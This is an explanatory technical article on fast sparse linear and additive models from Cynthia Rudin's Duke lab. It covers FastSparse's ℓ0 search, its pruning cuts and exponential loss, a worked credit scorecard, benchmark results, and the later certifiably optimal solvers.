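# Fast sparse linear and additive models from Cynthia Rudin's lab

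## What a sparse additive model is and how to set one up

A sparse additive model is a formula that predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default on a loan, from a table of data. Each feature (a column of the table) contributes a number of points, the points add up to a score, and a fixed function turns the score into a probability. In a sparse model, only a few terms carry points, so a person can read the whole formula and check a prediction with a calculator. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe how banks traditionally built similar credit scores by hand. A computer can now search for such a formula among far too many candidates to try one by one.

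The Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, directed by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is one group that writes programs for this search. According to Duke University, Rudin received the 2022 Squirrel AI Award, a million-dollar prize from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. She came to the subject through work on the New York City power grid. From 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' trouble tickets and from cable records going back to the 1880s. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that more complex methods gave no improvement over logistic regression. However, the power engineers could read the logistic models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) introduced FastSparse, the lab's central program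 for sparse additive models, in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail, loans and medical treatment, should rest on models that people can read. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand. She writes that simple classifiers often perform about as well as neural networks or boosted trees on structured data with meaningful features. She therefore calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, a belief that leads many people to accept black boxes. She also rejects the usual remedy of explaining a black box with a second model, because an explanation that agrees with the black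 box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Complicated models also leave more room for clerical errors. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. Rudin had not met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though she allowed that one might exist. Her 2025 essay limits the accuracy claim to noisy problems, in which people with identical records can have different outcomes, and excludes image recognition and language, where complex networks dominate. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she again told Ella Scallan that data on loans, criminal risk and health are often too noisy to support a black box's complexity.

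### From linear to additive models

A generalized linear model (GLM) predicts from a weighted sum of the features,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ,

which it passes through a fixed function. The weights w₁ to wₚ are the coefficients and w₀ is the intercept. Logistic regression is the most familiar GLM for yes/no outcomes, and its fixed function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

In a GLM on raw features, the score can only change linearly with each feature. If age has a positive coefficient, each extra year adds the same amount to the score, whether the person is 20 or 70. Rudin knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model in which that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for instance, should fall with age and then level off.

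A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each product with a function of the feature:

f(x) = w₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ).

Each g, called a shape function, depends on only one feature, so a single graph shows that feature's entire effect on the score. A GAM of this form therefore cannot represent interactions, such as a debt level that matters more for young borrowers than for old ones.

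The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models. Rudin replies that Breiman probably counted only linear models and unoptimized decision trees as simple. She says a GAM predicts far better than a linear model and still fits on a sheet of paper.

### Why count the coefficients

A GAM with hundreds of wiggles in its graphs is no easier to read than a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Rudin, Chudi Zhong and four others, includes constraining GAMs to make them sparser in its list of ten technical challenges. Sparsity here means that most coefficients are exactly zero. The features with nonzero coefficients form the model's support.

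The direct way to get sparsity is an ℓ0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount λ0 to the loss for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. The more common method, LASSO, uses an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This also sets some coefficients to zero, but it shrinks the rest.

To compare the two penalties, take a single coefficient w with loss ½(w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. A LASSO penalty of 1 × |w| moves the minimum to w = 2. An ℓ0 penalty of 1 leaves it at w = 3, where the loss plus penalty is 1, compared with 4.5 at w = 0. In this simple setting, LASSO needs a penalty weight of at least 1.5 to remove a worthless coefficient of 1.5, and that weight also shrinks every larger coefficient by 1.5. Liu and colleagues left the ℓ1 penalty out of FastSparse because they wanted models that were both very sparse and accurate, and expected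 the penalty to make such models worse.

A large advantage of LASSO is that its objective is convex, so a solver can follow the slope downhill to the best solution. The ℓ0 penalty is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its slope doesn't indicate which features to include. Choosing them becomes a combinatorial problem. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data. In the credit example below, there are roughly 10⁴⁵ ways to choose 19 of the 1,917 columns. FastSparse improves a starting model by exchanging one column at a time rather than trying every combination.

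### Setting up the problem

The set-up has three parts: encoding the features, choosing a loss, and choosing λ0.

**Encoding.** The user replaces each continuous column with a set of threshold features, yes/no columns that record whether the value is at or below a given number. For a column that contains the values 10, 30 and 80, the result is:

| Original value | ≤ 10 | ≤ 30 | ≤ 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
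| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the "≤ 10" column has a coefficient of 0.3, the "≤ 30" column has −0.5 and the last column has 0, then a row with the value 10 gets −0.2, a row with 30 gets −0.5, and a row with 80 gets 0. The weighted sum is a step function of the original feature, with one step for each nonzero coefficient. A model that is linear in the new columns is therefore additive in the original features, so a program that fits sparse GLMs can fit sparse GAMs without modification.

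Liu and colleagues write their thresholds as "≥" in the main text and "≤" in the published scorecards. The two forms can produce the same step functions, since reversing a yes/no column only changes the sign of its coefficient and shifts the intercept.

For most columns, Liu and colleagues used every value that occurs in the data as a threshold. This loses nothing on the training data, because any cut between two neighboring observed values splits the rows in the same way. It becomes wasteful when nearly every row has its own value. A Dutch dataset on reoffending, for example, has 20,000 rows and two age variables that are real numbers rather than integers. For these two variables they used 1,000 quantiles, which are cut points that divide the rows into groups of about equal size.

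In an earlier credit model, Chen and colleagues chose a limited set of thresholds for each feature before fitting, picking the cuts that best separated good loans from bad. They also required certain coefficients to be non-negative, which forces the predicted risk to move in one direction as the feature rises. Encoding every observed value instead leaves the choice of cuts to the ℓ0 penalty, but makes the table much wider.

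In the credit data, Liu and colleagues' encoding turned 23 features from credit bureau files into 1,917 columns, with 10,459 rows. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, supplied the data for a 2018 competition in explainable machine learning. They cover anonymized applications by homeowners for home equity lines of credit, which are secured on the house. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) gives the amounts requested as $5,000 to $150,000. The outcome is whether the customer was at least 90 days past due at any time in the 24 months after the account opened. Many of the encoded columns are nearly identical. For example, "rating ≤ 72" and "rating ≤ 73" differ only for applicants whose rating is exactly 73. This high correlation makes it hard for a search to identify which of several neighboring columns belongs in the model.

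**Loss.** Let y be +1 for a default and −1 for no default, and let f be the score. FastSparse offers two measures of how badly a score fits a row:

- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−yf))
- exponential loss: e^(−yf)

Both losses are small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. They differ most when the model is badly wrong. When yf = −3, the logistic loss is about 3.05 and the exponential loss is about 20.1, so a few mislabeled rows can affect an exponential-loss model much more. Liu and colleagues see no clear disadvantage in the exponential loss. Its main benefit is speed, because a short formula gives the best value of each coefficient when the columns are yes/no. They also say that minimizing it maximizes a stand-in for AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

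The losses need different formulas for turning a score into a probability:

- logistic: P(y = 1) = e^f / (1 + e^f)
- exponential: P(y = 1) = e^(2f) / (1 + e^(2f))

The factor of two comes from the exponential loss. Among applicants with the same features and a true default rate p, the average loss at score f is p·e^(−f) + (1 − p)·e^f. This is smallest when e^(2f) = p/(1 − p), so the best score is half the logarithm of the odds. With the logistic loss, the best score is the full logarithm of the odds.

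**Choosing λ0.** The program then looks for the coefficients that minimize

(sum of the losses over all rows) + λ0 × (number of nonzero coefficients).

With the logistic loss, Liu and colleagues also add a small ℓ2 penalty, λ2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, to speed up the calculation.

A larger λ0 gives a model with fewer steps. Liu and colleagues set it to 5 for the scorecard below. Under the exponential loss, a model that scores everyone at zero has a loss of 1 per row, or about 8,400 in total on the training set, which is four fifths of the records. In an optimal model, each step must lower the total loss by at least 5, around 0.06% of that starting figure. A second step on a feature already in the model adds the same penalty as a first step on a new one, so the penalty helps only indirectly if a user mainly wants fewer features to collect. No rule gives the right λ0 in advance,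 so Liu and colleagues fitted models for a range of values and compared them on held-out data.

The lab distributes the method as a Python package, *fastSparseGAMs*, which can be installed from PyPI with `pip install fastsparsegams`. FastSparse builds on L0Learn, an earlier ℓ0 solver by Hussein Hazimeh, Rahul Mazumder and colleagues, and the package's function calls are almost the same as L0Learn's.

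### A worked prediction

The FICO scorecard that Liu and colleagues published for the exponential loss has 19 steps on 11 features and an intercept of −0.258. The table applies it to an invented applicant, with points given to three decimals. The feature meanings follow the variable list in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020). A "trade" is a credit account, and an "inquiry" is a lender's request to see the credit file.

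| Feature | Meaning | Steps and points | Applicant | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExternalRiskEstimate | Combined risk rating; higher is safer | ≤ 63: +0.183; ≤ 70: +0.139; ≤ 74: +0.229; ≤ 83: +0.257 | 72 | +0.486 |
| AverageMInFile | Average months in file | ≤ 51: +0.184; ≤ 75: +0.172 | 60 | +0.172 |
| NumSatisfactoryTrades | Satisfactory accounts | ≤ 13: +0.202; ≤ 31: +0.192 | 20 | +0.192 |
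| PercentTradesNeverDelq | Percentage of accounts never delinquent | ≤ 96: +0.265 | 100 | 0 |
| MSinceMostRecentDelq | Months since last delinquency | ≤ 33: +0.232 | 40 | 0 |
| NumTotalTrades | Total accounts | ≤ 8: +0.101 | 25 | 0 |
| PercentInstallTrades | Percentage of installment accounts | ≤ 46: −0.231 | 30 | −0.231 |
| MSinceMostRecentInq | Months since last inquiry, excluding the past 7 days | ≤ −8: −0.772; ≤ 0: +0.364 | 2 | 0 |
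| NumInqLast6M | Inquiries in the last 6 months | ≤ 5: −0.276 | 1 | −0.276 |
| NetFractionRevolvingBurden | Revolving balance as a percentage of the credit limit | ≤ 37: −0.190; ≤ 73: −0.274 | 30 | −0.464 |
| NumRevolvingTradesWBalance | Revolving accounts with a balance | ≤ 5: −0.104; ≤ 7: −0.194 | 3 | −0.298 |

The score is

−0.258 + 0.486 + 0.172 + 0.192 − 0.231 − 0.276 − 0.464 − 0.298 = −0.677.

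Doubling the score gives −1.355, and e^(−1.355) is 0.258. The predicted risk of default is 0.258 / 1.258, or about 20.5%. A user who forgot to double it would get 33.7%.

The threshold of −8 in the inquiry row picks up FICO's codes for missing values. The applicant's delinquency figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since a real borrower with no delinquent accounts would have a code instead of the 40 months.

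The table also shows what would change the prediction. A rating of 71 or 74 would not change the score. A rating of 70 would cross a step, adding 0.139 points to the score and bringing the predicted risk to 25.4%. Crossing that step adds 0.139 points for every applicant, but the effect on predicted risk depends on the applicant's starting score.

Four of the 19 steps depend on ExternalRiskEstimate, which FICO describes only as a "consolidated version of risk markers". The scorecard shows how much this rating counts, but not how it was calculated. The points are also not advice to the borrower. Rudin stresses that a model can be interpretable without being causal, and the −0.231 for a low share of installment accounts is no evidence that closing such an account would make this applicant more likely to repay.

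## How FastSparse finds the model

FastSparse searches for a scorecard by changing an existing model a little at a time and keeping the changes that lower the loss. Liu and colleagues kept the outline of L0Learn's search and sped up its slowest parts. The program works in this order:

1. It begins with a warm start, a model from an earlier and quicker fit.
2. It runs coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, until no single adjustment helps.
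3. It removes one feature from the support. If the loss is no higher without that feature, the feature stays out.
4. Otherwise, it ranks the features outside the support by gradient and tries them as replacements, one after another.
5. If a replacement brings the loss below its value before the removal, the program makes the swap, refits all the coefficients and returns to step 3. If no replacement does, it restores the old feature and removes a different one.
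6. It stops when it has tried to remove every feature in the support without success.

The warm start usually comes from the solution to a neighboring problem. L0Learn fits a series of models with decreasing values of λ0, starting each fit from the previous solution. Hazimeh, Mazumder and Nonet (2022, *L0Learn*) list this as one of the techniques that keep the series fast, and FastSparse reuses that part of the code.

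The gradient in step 4 is the slope of the loss as a feature's coefficient moves away from zero. A steep slope means that even a small coefficient would lower the loss noticeably. In *Learning Sparse Classifiers*, Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder (2020) use the same ranking in L0Learn's search for classification models. They found that trying only the top 5% of the columns often led to the same solution as trying all of them. In the credit data, 5% would be about 96 of the 1,917 columns. The published FastSparse pseudocode goes through the whole ranking, but FastSparse can rule out most candidates with little computation.

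The search ends when it finds no exchange of one feature in the support for one outside it that lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues call this state swap 1-OPT. For a model with 19 of the 1,917 columns, a full round covers 19 × 1,898 = 36,062 possible exchanges. Each trial adjusts only the new feature's coefficient, so the search can miss an exchange that would lower the loss only after a full refit. It can also miss improvements that require swapping two features at once. Dedieu and colleagues define searches that exchange up to m features together. A large enough m guarantees the best model, but the time per round grows with m. They observed that m = 1 can reach the best model on some hard problems with highly correlated features.

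### Coordinate descent with the logistic loss

No formula gives the best value of a coefficient under the logistic loss. L0Learn therefore works with a parabola that touches the loss at the current coefficient and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let G be the total logistic loss plus the ℓ2 penalty, and let g be its slope with respect to the coefficient w. If w changes by an amount s, then

G(w + s) ≤ G(w) + g·s + ½L·s².

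Here L is a number that the curvature of the loss never exceeds. For a yes/no column, it is a quarter of the number of "yes" rows, apart from a small term for the ℓ2 penalty. The parabola has its lowest point at

c = w − g/L.

The thresholding rule then sets the new coefficient to

- c, if |c| ≥ √(2λ0/L)
- 0, otherwise.

The cutoff follows from the ℓ0 penalty. The parabola is ½Lc² lower at c than at zero, so a nonzero coefficient makes up for the fixed penalty λ0 only if ½Lc² is at least λ0. Suppose λ0 = 5 and a column has 4,000 "yes" rows. Then L = 1,000 and the cutoff is 0.1. For a column with 400 "yes" rows, L = 100 and the cutoff rises to about 0.32. A step that affects fewer people therefore needs a larger coefficient to stay in the model.

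The parabola makes each update quick to compute, but the updates are small. Theorem 4.1 in Liu and colleagues' paper shows that, with the support fixed, a step under this rule never passes the minimum of the true loss. When a step starts to the left of the minimum, the loss has a negative slope. The parabola has the same slope at the starting point but bends upward at least as fast as the loss. The step ends where the parabola's slope reaches zero, which is therefore at or before the minimum of the loss.

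A step can fall well short of the minimum. A row with predicted probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.1. If every row had a predicted probability near 0.1, the true curvature would be about 36% of L, so a step would cover only about that fraction of the distance to the minimum. Repeating such steps for thousands of replacements that are then rejected wastes most of the computation.

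### Rejecting a replacement early

FastSparse can reject a replacement without finding its best coefficient, by proving that even the best coefficient would leave the loss too high. The logistic loss is convex, so it lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Two tangents on opposite sides of the minimum therefore cross at a height that the loss cannot go below, and this lower bound is called a linear cut.

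Ordinary steps all stay on one side of the minimum, so the program doubles the step and checks whether the slope has changed sign. If it has, the program tests the midpoint between the single and double steps to get a closer pair of points around the minimum. If the doubled step is still too short, the program tries a tripled one. In the example with 36% steps, doubling covers 72% of the distance and tripling covers 108%. If the tripled step is too short, the program takes ordinary steps, up to ten by default, and then calculates the loss.

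For tangents at x₁ and x₂ with slopes α₁ and α₂ of opposite sign, the linear cut is

[α₁f(x₂) − α₂f(x₁) + α₁α₂(x₁ − x₂)] / (α₁ − α₂).

Suppose the best loss so far is 100. With the replacement's coefficient at x = 0, the loss is 103 and the slope is −2. At x = 1, the loss is 102.5 and the slope is 1. The tangents are 103 − 2x and 101.5 + x, which cross at x = 0.5 and a height of 102. No coefficient for this feature can bring the loss below 102, so the program drops the feature. If the bound were 99, the program would have to find a near-optimal coefficient and calculate the actual loss, because a bound below 100 does not prove that the feature helps.

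The ℓ2 penalty allows stronger bounds. It gives the loss a curvature of at least 2λ2 everywhere, so the loss lies above a parabola as well as above a tangent. The lowest point of that parabola gives a bound from a single point:

f(x₁) − α₁²/(4λ2).

With a loss of 103 and a slope of 2, the bound is 102 when λ2 = 1. When λ2 = 0.001, the bound is −897, which is useless because the loss is never negative. At that λ2 and the same loss, the one-point bound could reject a feature only if its slope were below about 0.11.

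FastSparse still tries the one-point bound first, at a coefficient of zero, because it has already calculated the slope there for the ranking. All the replacements start from the same loss and are ranked from the steepest slope to the flattest, so once one fails this test, every later one must fail too.

A two-point quadratic cut uses the place where two such parabolas cross:

x̂ = [f(x₂) − f(x₁) + α₁x₁ − α₂x₂ + λ2(x₂² − x₁²)] / [α₁ − α₂ − 2λ2(x₁ − x₂)]

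bound = f(x₁) + α₁(x̂ − x₁) + λ2(x̂ − x₁)².

The paper's main text has f(x̂) where the bound should have f(x₁), but the appendix proof ends with the correct formula. In the example above, the bound rises from 102 to 102.25 when λ2 = 1, and only to 102.00025 when λ2 = 0.001.

The published theorem also omits a condition. The crossing height is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if x̂ lies at or between the lowest points of the two parabolas. For example, suppose λ2 = 1 and the curve equals x² up to x = 1 and x² + 10(x − 1)² beyond it. The parabolas at x = −1 and x = 2 cross at a height of 2.25, although the curve's minimum is 0. The program could then drop a useful feature. This problem should be rare when λ2 is small. With λ2 = 0.001 and a slope of 2, a parabola's lowest point is 1,000 units away, far beyond any plausible coefficient.

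### The exponential loss

With the exponential loss and yes/no features, the program needs no parabolas or cuts. Each feature is coded as −1 or 1, and each row has a weight equal to its current loss, e^(−yf). H is the sum of these weights, and d is the feature's weighted error, the share of H on rows where the feature and the outcome have opposite signs.

Adding the feature with coefficient w multiplies the loss by e^(−w) on the rows where the signs agree and by e^w on the others. The new total is

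H × [(1 − d)e^(−w) + d·e^w].

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − d)e^(−w) = d·e^w, and therefore

w = ½ ln((1 − d)/d).

At this value, the loss is 2H√(d(1 − d)). AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, uses the same formula for its weights. Liu and colleagues add the ℓ0 penalty, which AdaBoost lacks.

The feature should enter only if it lowers the loss by more than λ0. Solving H − 2H√(d(1 − d)) ≤ λ0 for d gives the interval in which the program rejects it:

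½ ± √(λ0(2H − λ0)) / (2H).

With H = 100 and λ0 = 5, the interval runs from about 0.344 to 0.656. The table compares three features.

| Weighted error d | Best coefficient | New loss | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.424 | 91.7 | 8.3 | Enters |
| 0.40 | 0.203 | 98.0 | 2.0 | Rejected |
| 0.70 | −0.424 | 91.7 | 8.3 | Enters |

A feature that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is wrong 30% of the time, since a negative coefficient reverses it. Features with an error near 50% carry little information. The interval of rejected errors narrows as the total loss grows relative to λ0. At the credit model's starting loss of about 8,400, with λ0 set to 5, FastSparse rejects only features with a weighted error between about 0.483 and 0.517.

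For a feature already in the model, the program first removes its contribution, recalculates H and d, and applies the same test. Both calculations are quick because changing one coefficient only multiplies each row's weight by a known factor.

The scorecard in the previous section codes features as 0 and 1 rather than −1 and 1, which does not change the predictions. A coefficient of 0.424 on a −1/1 feature becomes a step of 0.847 points on the 0/1 feature, and the intercept falls by 0.424. The closed formula, however, requires yes/no features. With a continuous column such as raw income, the rows' losses change by many different factors, and the formula no longer solves the equation. Users who want to leave continuous columns unencoded therefore need the logistic loss. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues did not run the exponential version on their synthetic data.

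### Which feature to remove first

The order in which the program tries removing features also affects its speed. An unsuccessful removal is slow because the program must rule out every replacement before it restores the old feature. L0Learn checks the support in a fixed order and starts over after each successful swap, so it keeps rechecking the same good features at the front of the list.

FastSparse counts how many times it has tried and failed to replace each feature, and checks the features with the fewest failures first. Liu and colleagues reason that a feature that has survived many attempts is probably important, so a better replacement is unlikely.

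In their example, the support consists of features 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and 15. Feature 5 is a better choice than 3, and 10 is better than 9. The table lists the checks under each method, with ties in the queue broken by feature number.

| Stage | Fixed order | Priority queue |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first swap | 1, 3 → 5 | 1, 3 → 5 |
| Up to the second swap | 1, 5, 7, 9 → 10 | 5, 7, 9 → 10 |
| Final round | 1, 5, 7, 10, 11, 15 | 10, 11, 15, 1, 5, 7 |
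| Total checks | 12 | 11 |

The queue saves only one check here, since both methods must finish with a full round of failures. The saving is larger when a model needs more swaps. Suppose the first nine features of a 19-feature model are good and each of the other ten needs one swap. If each replacement takes its predecessor's place in the list, the fixed order requires 164 checks and the queue requires 47. The queue changes only the order in which features are checked, so it works with either loss.

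### Settings and software

The main tradeoff in choosing a loss for a table of threshold features is that the exponential loss is faster but more sensitive to mislabeled rows than the logistic loss. Liu and colleagues also note that the logistic loss tends to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome.

Users usually choose λ0 by cross-validation. The program splits the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats until it has left out each part once. Liu and colleagues used five parts. The L0Learn interface, which FastSparse reuses, uses ten by default and tries up to 100 values of λ0. Hazimeh and colleagues designed the automatic list of values to avoid producing the same model twice.

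L0Learn's Python tutorial demonstrates the procedure on artificial data with 500 rows and 1,000 columns, ten of which affect the outcome. It tries five values of λ2 along with the λ0 series and takes the pair with the lowest error. The chosen model contains exactly the ten correct columns. Three of the λ2 values give almost the same error, so the precise choice of λ2 matters little in this example. With real data, the model with the lowest error may have too many steps to read easily, and a user may prefer a larger λ0 that reduces accuracy only slightly. Values of λ0 also do not transfer between datasets of different sizes. The loss is a sum over rows, so a λ0 of 5 is a weaker penalty relative to the loss when there are more rows.

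A user cannot ask for a model with exactly k steps. In the tutorial's first example, the series jumps from three nonzero coefficients to five and then to seven. *ParaDeAl* (2026) presents a solver that fixes the model size, and names this as the main difference from L0Learn. Rudin's lab took the fixed-size approach in *FasterRisk* (2022). That program adds one feature at a time and keeps several of the best partial models at each stage, a method called beam search. It also limits every coefficient to the range −5 to 5. *FastSurvival* (2024) applies beam search to the Cox model, which predicts the time until an event such as death.

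In the *fastsparsegams* package, a cross-validated fit with the logistic loss looks like this:

`fastsparsegams.cvfit(X, y, loss="Logistic", penalty="L0L2", algorithm="CDPSI", num_folds=5)`

The `algorithm` setting is easy to overlook. According to L0Learn's *fit function* reference, the default, `"CD"`, runs coordinate descent alone, and `"CDPSI"` adds the local search with swaps. A user who keeps the default should not expect a swap 1-OPT model. Other useful settings are:

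- `max_support_size` ends the series once models reach a given size. The default is 100, and Hazimeh, Mazumder and Nonet, in *Fast Algorithms for Best Subset Selection*, recommend a small fraction of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.
- `lambda_grid` replaces the automatic λ0 values with the user's own.
- `exclude_first_k` exempts the first k columns from the ℓ0 penalty, for features that an expert wants to keep.
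- `screen_size` sets how many columns the initial screening covers. The default of 1,000 is about half of the encoded credit data.
- `lows` and `highs` set limits on the coefficients. A lower limit of zero on every "rating ≤ t" column, for instance, would prevent the predicted risk from rising with a better credit rating.

According to L0Learn's tutorial, the coefficient limits work with coordinate descent but not yet with the swap search. A user who wants to guarantee a coefficient's sign and also use swaps will need to check whether the installed version supports both together.

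PyPI's *fastSparse* page lists version 0.1.2, with prebuilt files for Python 3.7 to 3.11, or up to 3.9 on Windows. InterpretML's *fastSparse* repository (2022) also provides the research code as an R package with a Python wrapper. It includes a function that converts continuous columns into threshold features.

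## How fast the search is and how close it comes to the best model

In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared the running times of FastSparse and L0Learn on three real datasets. The two programs share much of their C++ code, so the differences in running time come mainly from FastSparse's cuts, feature ordering and exponential loss.

| Data | Outcome | Rows | Columns after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
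| FICO | At least 90 days past due within 24 months | 10,459 | 1,917 |
| COMPAS | Arrest within two years of release | 6,907 | 134 |
| Netherlands | Any new charge within four years | 20,000 | 2,024 |

Each program ran on eight processor cores with five-fold cross-validation and the same penalty settings. FastSparse was generally two to five times faster than L0Learn, with practically the same AUC. The exponential version was about four times faster.

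On the FICO data, the team added the improvements one at a time. Using linear cuts alone was faster than L0Learn at every setting. Quadratic cuts saved more time when λ2 was 0.001, the larger of the two values shown, and the priority queue saved still more. The exponential loss was the fastest.

The paper also gives training times for four sample models:

| Data | λ0 | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
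|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 5 | 3.15 seconds | 5.95 seconds |
| Netherlands | 7 | 2.73 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Each figure is for a single model. Choosing among eight values of λ0 with five-fold cross-validation takes 40 fits, or about two minutes at 3.15 seconds each.

A separate test measured the effect of ordering features with a priority queue, on a linear regression problem that uses neither FastSparse's cuts nor its exponential loss. The queue reduced the time for 100 values of λ0 by 36%, from 184 seconds to 117.

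### Accuracy against other sparse methods

On real data nobody knows which features belong in the model, so Liu and colleagues also generated five artificial datasets, each with 800 training rows, 160 test rows and 1,000 columns. Every 40th column, 25 in all, was a true feature with a coefficient of 1, and the other columns had no effect. The correlation between columns fell with distance, from 0.9 for neighbors to about 0.015 between one true feature and the next, so the main difficulty was telling each true feature from its neighbors.

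The team measured how well a model recovered the true features with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of chosen features that are true and R is the share of true features that the model chose. If there are 25 true features, a model that picks 25 features, 20 of them true, has P = R = 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.8. A model that picks all 25 true features and 75 others has P = 0.25 and R = 1, for an F1 score of 0.4.

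FastSparse and L0Learn tied for the best results. Both had higher AUC and recovered the true features better than LASSO and MCP, a non-convex penalty that shrinks large coefficients less than LASSO does. Adding an ℓ2 penalty to LASSO helped little, and larger ℓ2 penalties made its results worse. On the COMPAS and Netherlands data, FastSparse and L0Learn again tied, ahead of LASSO and MCP in AUC and accuracy. On FICO, however, Liu and colleagues describe the curves for FastSparse and L0Learn as similar to those of the other methods.

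The speed tests leave out LASSO and MCP, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge run faster because their penalties are continuous. The team also left out ABESS, another solver that swaps features, because it often returned "nan" (not a number) instead of coefficients. FastSparse's own developers produced all of these results.

*FasterRisk*, a paper from the same lab later in 2022, reports a less favorable result. It compares the training loss of FastSparse, run with its default λ0 values, with that of the paper's own beam search on nine datasets. FastSparse found high-quality models sometimes, but not as consistently as the beam search. It also failed to keep the coefficients within the required limits on the mushroom and spam datasets. The paper gives these shortcomings as a main reason for developing the new method.

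Tests of L0Learn from outside the lab give indirect evidence about FastSparse. *Relax and Follow* (2026) includes a logistic regression test with 1,000 columns, 25 true features and a correlation of 0.9, much like the 2022 design. Local search with swaps consistently improved the results of every method tested. The paper also attributes L0Learn's slowness on logistic problems to the lack of a coefficient formula, which FastSparse's cuts work around. In *ParaDeAl*, the new solver was 5.9 to 268 times faster than L0Learn on the two smaller of three grids of settings, with L0Learn running on a CPU. The solver matched L0Learn's accuracy on sparse models only when it used pair swaps. L0Learn is therefore no longer a demanding benchmark for speed, but the swaps FastSparse inherited from it are still useful.

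### Why a finished search proves nothing

FastSparse stops at a swap 1-OPT model, which may not be the best one. Suppose a model may use two of the features A, B, C and D, with these losses:

| Features | Loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| C and D | 8 |
| Any other pair | 12 |

Starting from A and B, exchanging any one feature raises the loss to 12, so the search stops at a loss of 10 and never reaches C and D. The tie with L0Learn is weak evidence of optimality, because both programs use the same kind of search and can stop at the same suboptimal model.

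A method called branch and bound can prove that a model is optimal. The solver splits all the candidate models into those that may use feature A and those that may not, then splits each group again on another feature. These groups are the nodes of a tree. For each node, the solver calculates a lower bound on the loss of every model in it.

Suppose the best model so far has a loss of 100. If no model without feature A can have a loss below 103, the solver discards all of them at once. If the lower bound on the loss for models with feature A is 96, the solver splits that group further. The optimality gap is then 4%, because the best possible loss lies between 96 and 100. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that its best model is optimal. FastSparse's cuts use similar reasoning, but each cut rules out only one replacement feature.

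In 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that an exact solver might take several days or run out of memory on even a modest problem. They suggested starting such a solver from a FastSparse model, since a good starting model lets it discard nodes sooner.

### OKRidge

A year later, the lab released its own exact solver for linear regression, *OKRidge* (Liu, Rosen and colleagues, 2023). It minimizes the squared error plus an ℓ2 penalty, with at most k nonzero coefficients. The researchers wanted to find the differential equations behind physical systems from measurements. In a chaotic system, an equation with the wrong terms can fit the training data well but quickly become inaccurate beyond it, so they wanted proof that they had found the best set of terms.

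Its quick lower bound starts from ordinary ridge regression, which uses all p features and has an exact solution. A model with k features must set at least p − k of those coefficients to zero, and each one it removes raises the loss. The bound is

(ridge loss) + (λ2 + λ) × (sum of the p − k smallest squared coefficients),

where λ can be as large as the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, a measure of how distinct the columns are. Suppose the ridge loss is 50, the coefficients are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and λ2 + λ = 4. Any model with two features then has a loss of at least 50 + 4 × (0.25 + 0.01) = 51.04.

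Correlated columns are difficult because the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero when columns are nearly identical, so the bound depends almost entirely on λ2. OKRidge can tighten the bound with a slower iterative calculation, and it uses beam search to find good models. It certified optimal models orders of magnitude faster than Gurobi, a commercial solver, but it handles only linear regression.

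### Certifying logistic models

Jiachang Liu, who was first author on FastSparse and OKRidge, continued this work at Cornell University with Andrea Lodi and Soroosh Shafiee. Their solvers handle both linear and logistic regression. The solvers limit the model to k features, add an ℓ2 penalty and keep every coefficient between −M and M.

The solver calculates a lower bound by allowing features to be partly in the model. Each feature has a share z between 0 and 1, the shares add up to at most k, and a coefficient w adds a penalty of λ2w²/z. For a coefficient of 1, the penalty is λ2 if the feature is fully in the model and 2λ2 if its share is one half. The larger penalty discourages spreading small coefficients over many features, which makes the bound tighter.

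Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, solved this relaxed problem with repeated gradient steps and a fast sorting routine. Stopping such a calculation early gives a value above the true minimum, which is not a valid lower bound, so they derived a safe bound from the dual problem. They certified optimal models for four datasets:

- artificial linear regression data with 16,000 rows and columns, in 79 seconds
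- artificial logistic regression data of the same size, in 626 seconds
- data on cancer drug response with 2,300 columns, in 41 seconds
- DOROTHEA, a drug-discovery dataset with 91,598 columns, in 91 seconds.

The commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK either exceeded the half-hour limit or took much longer.

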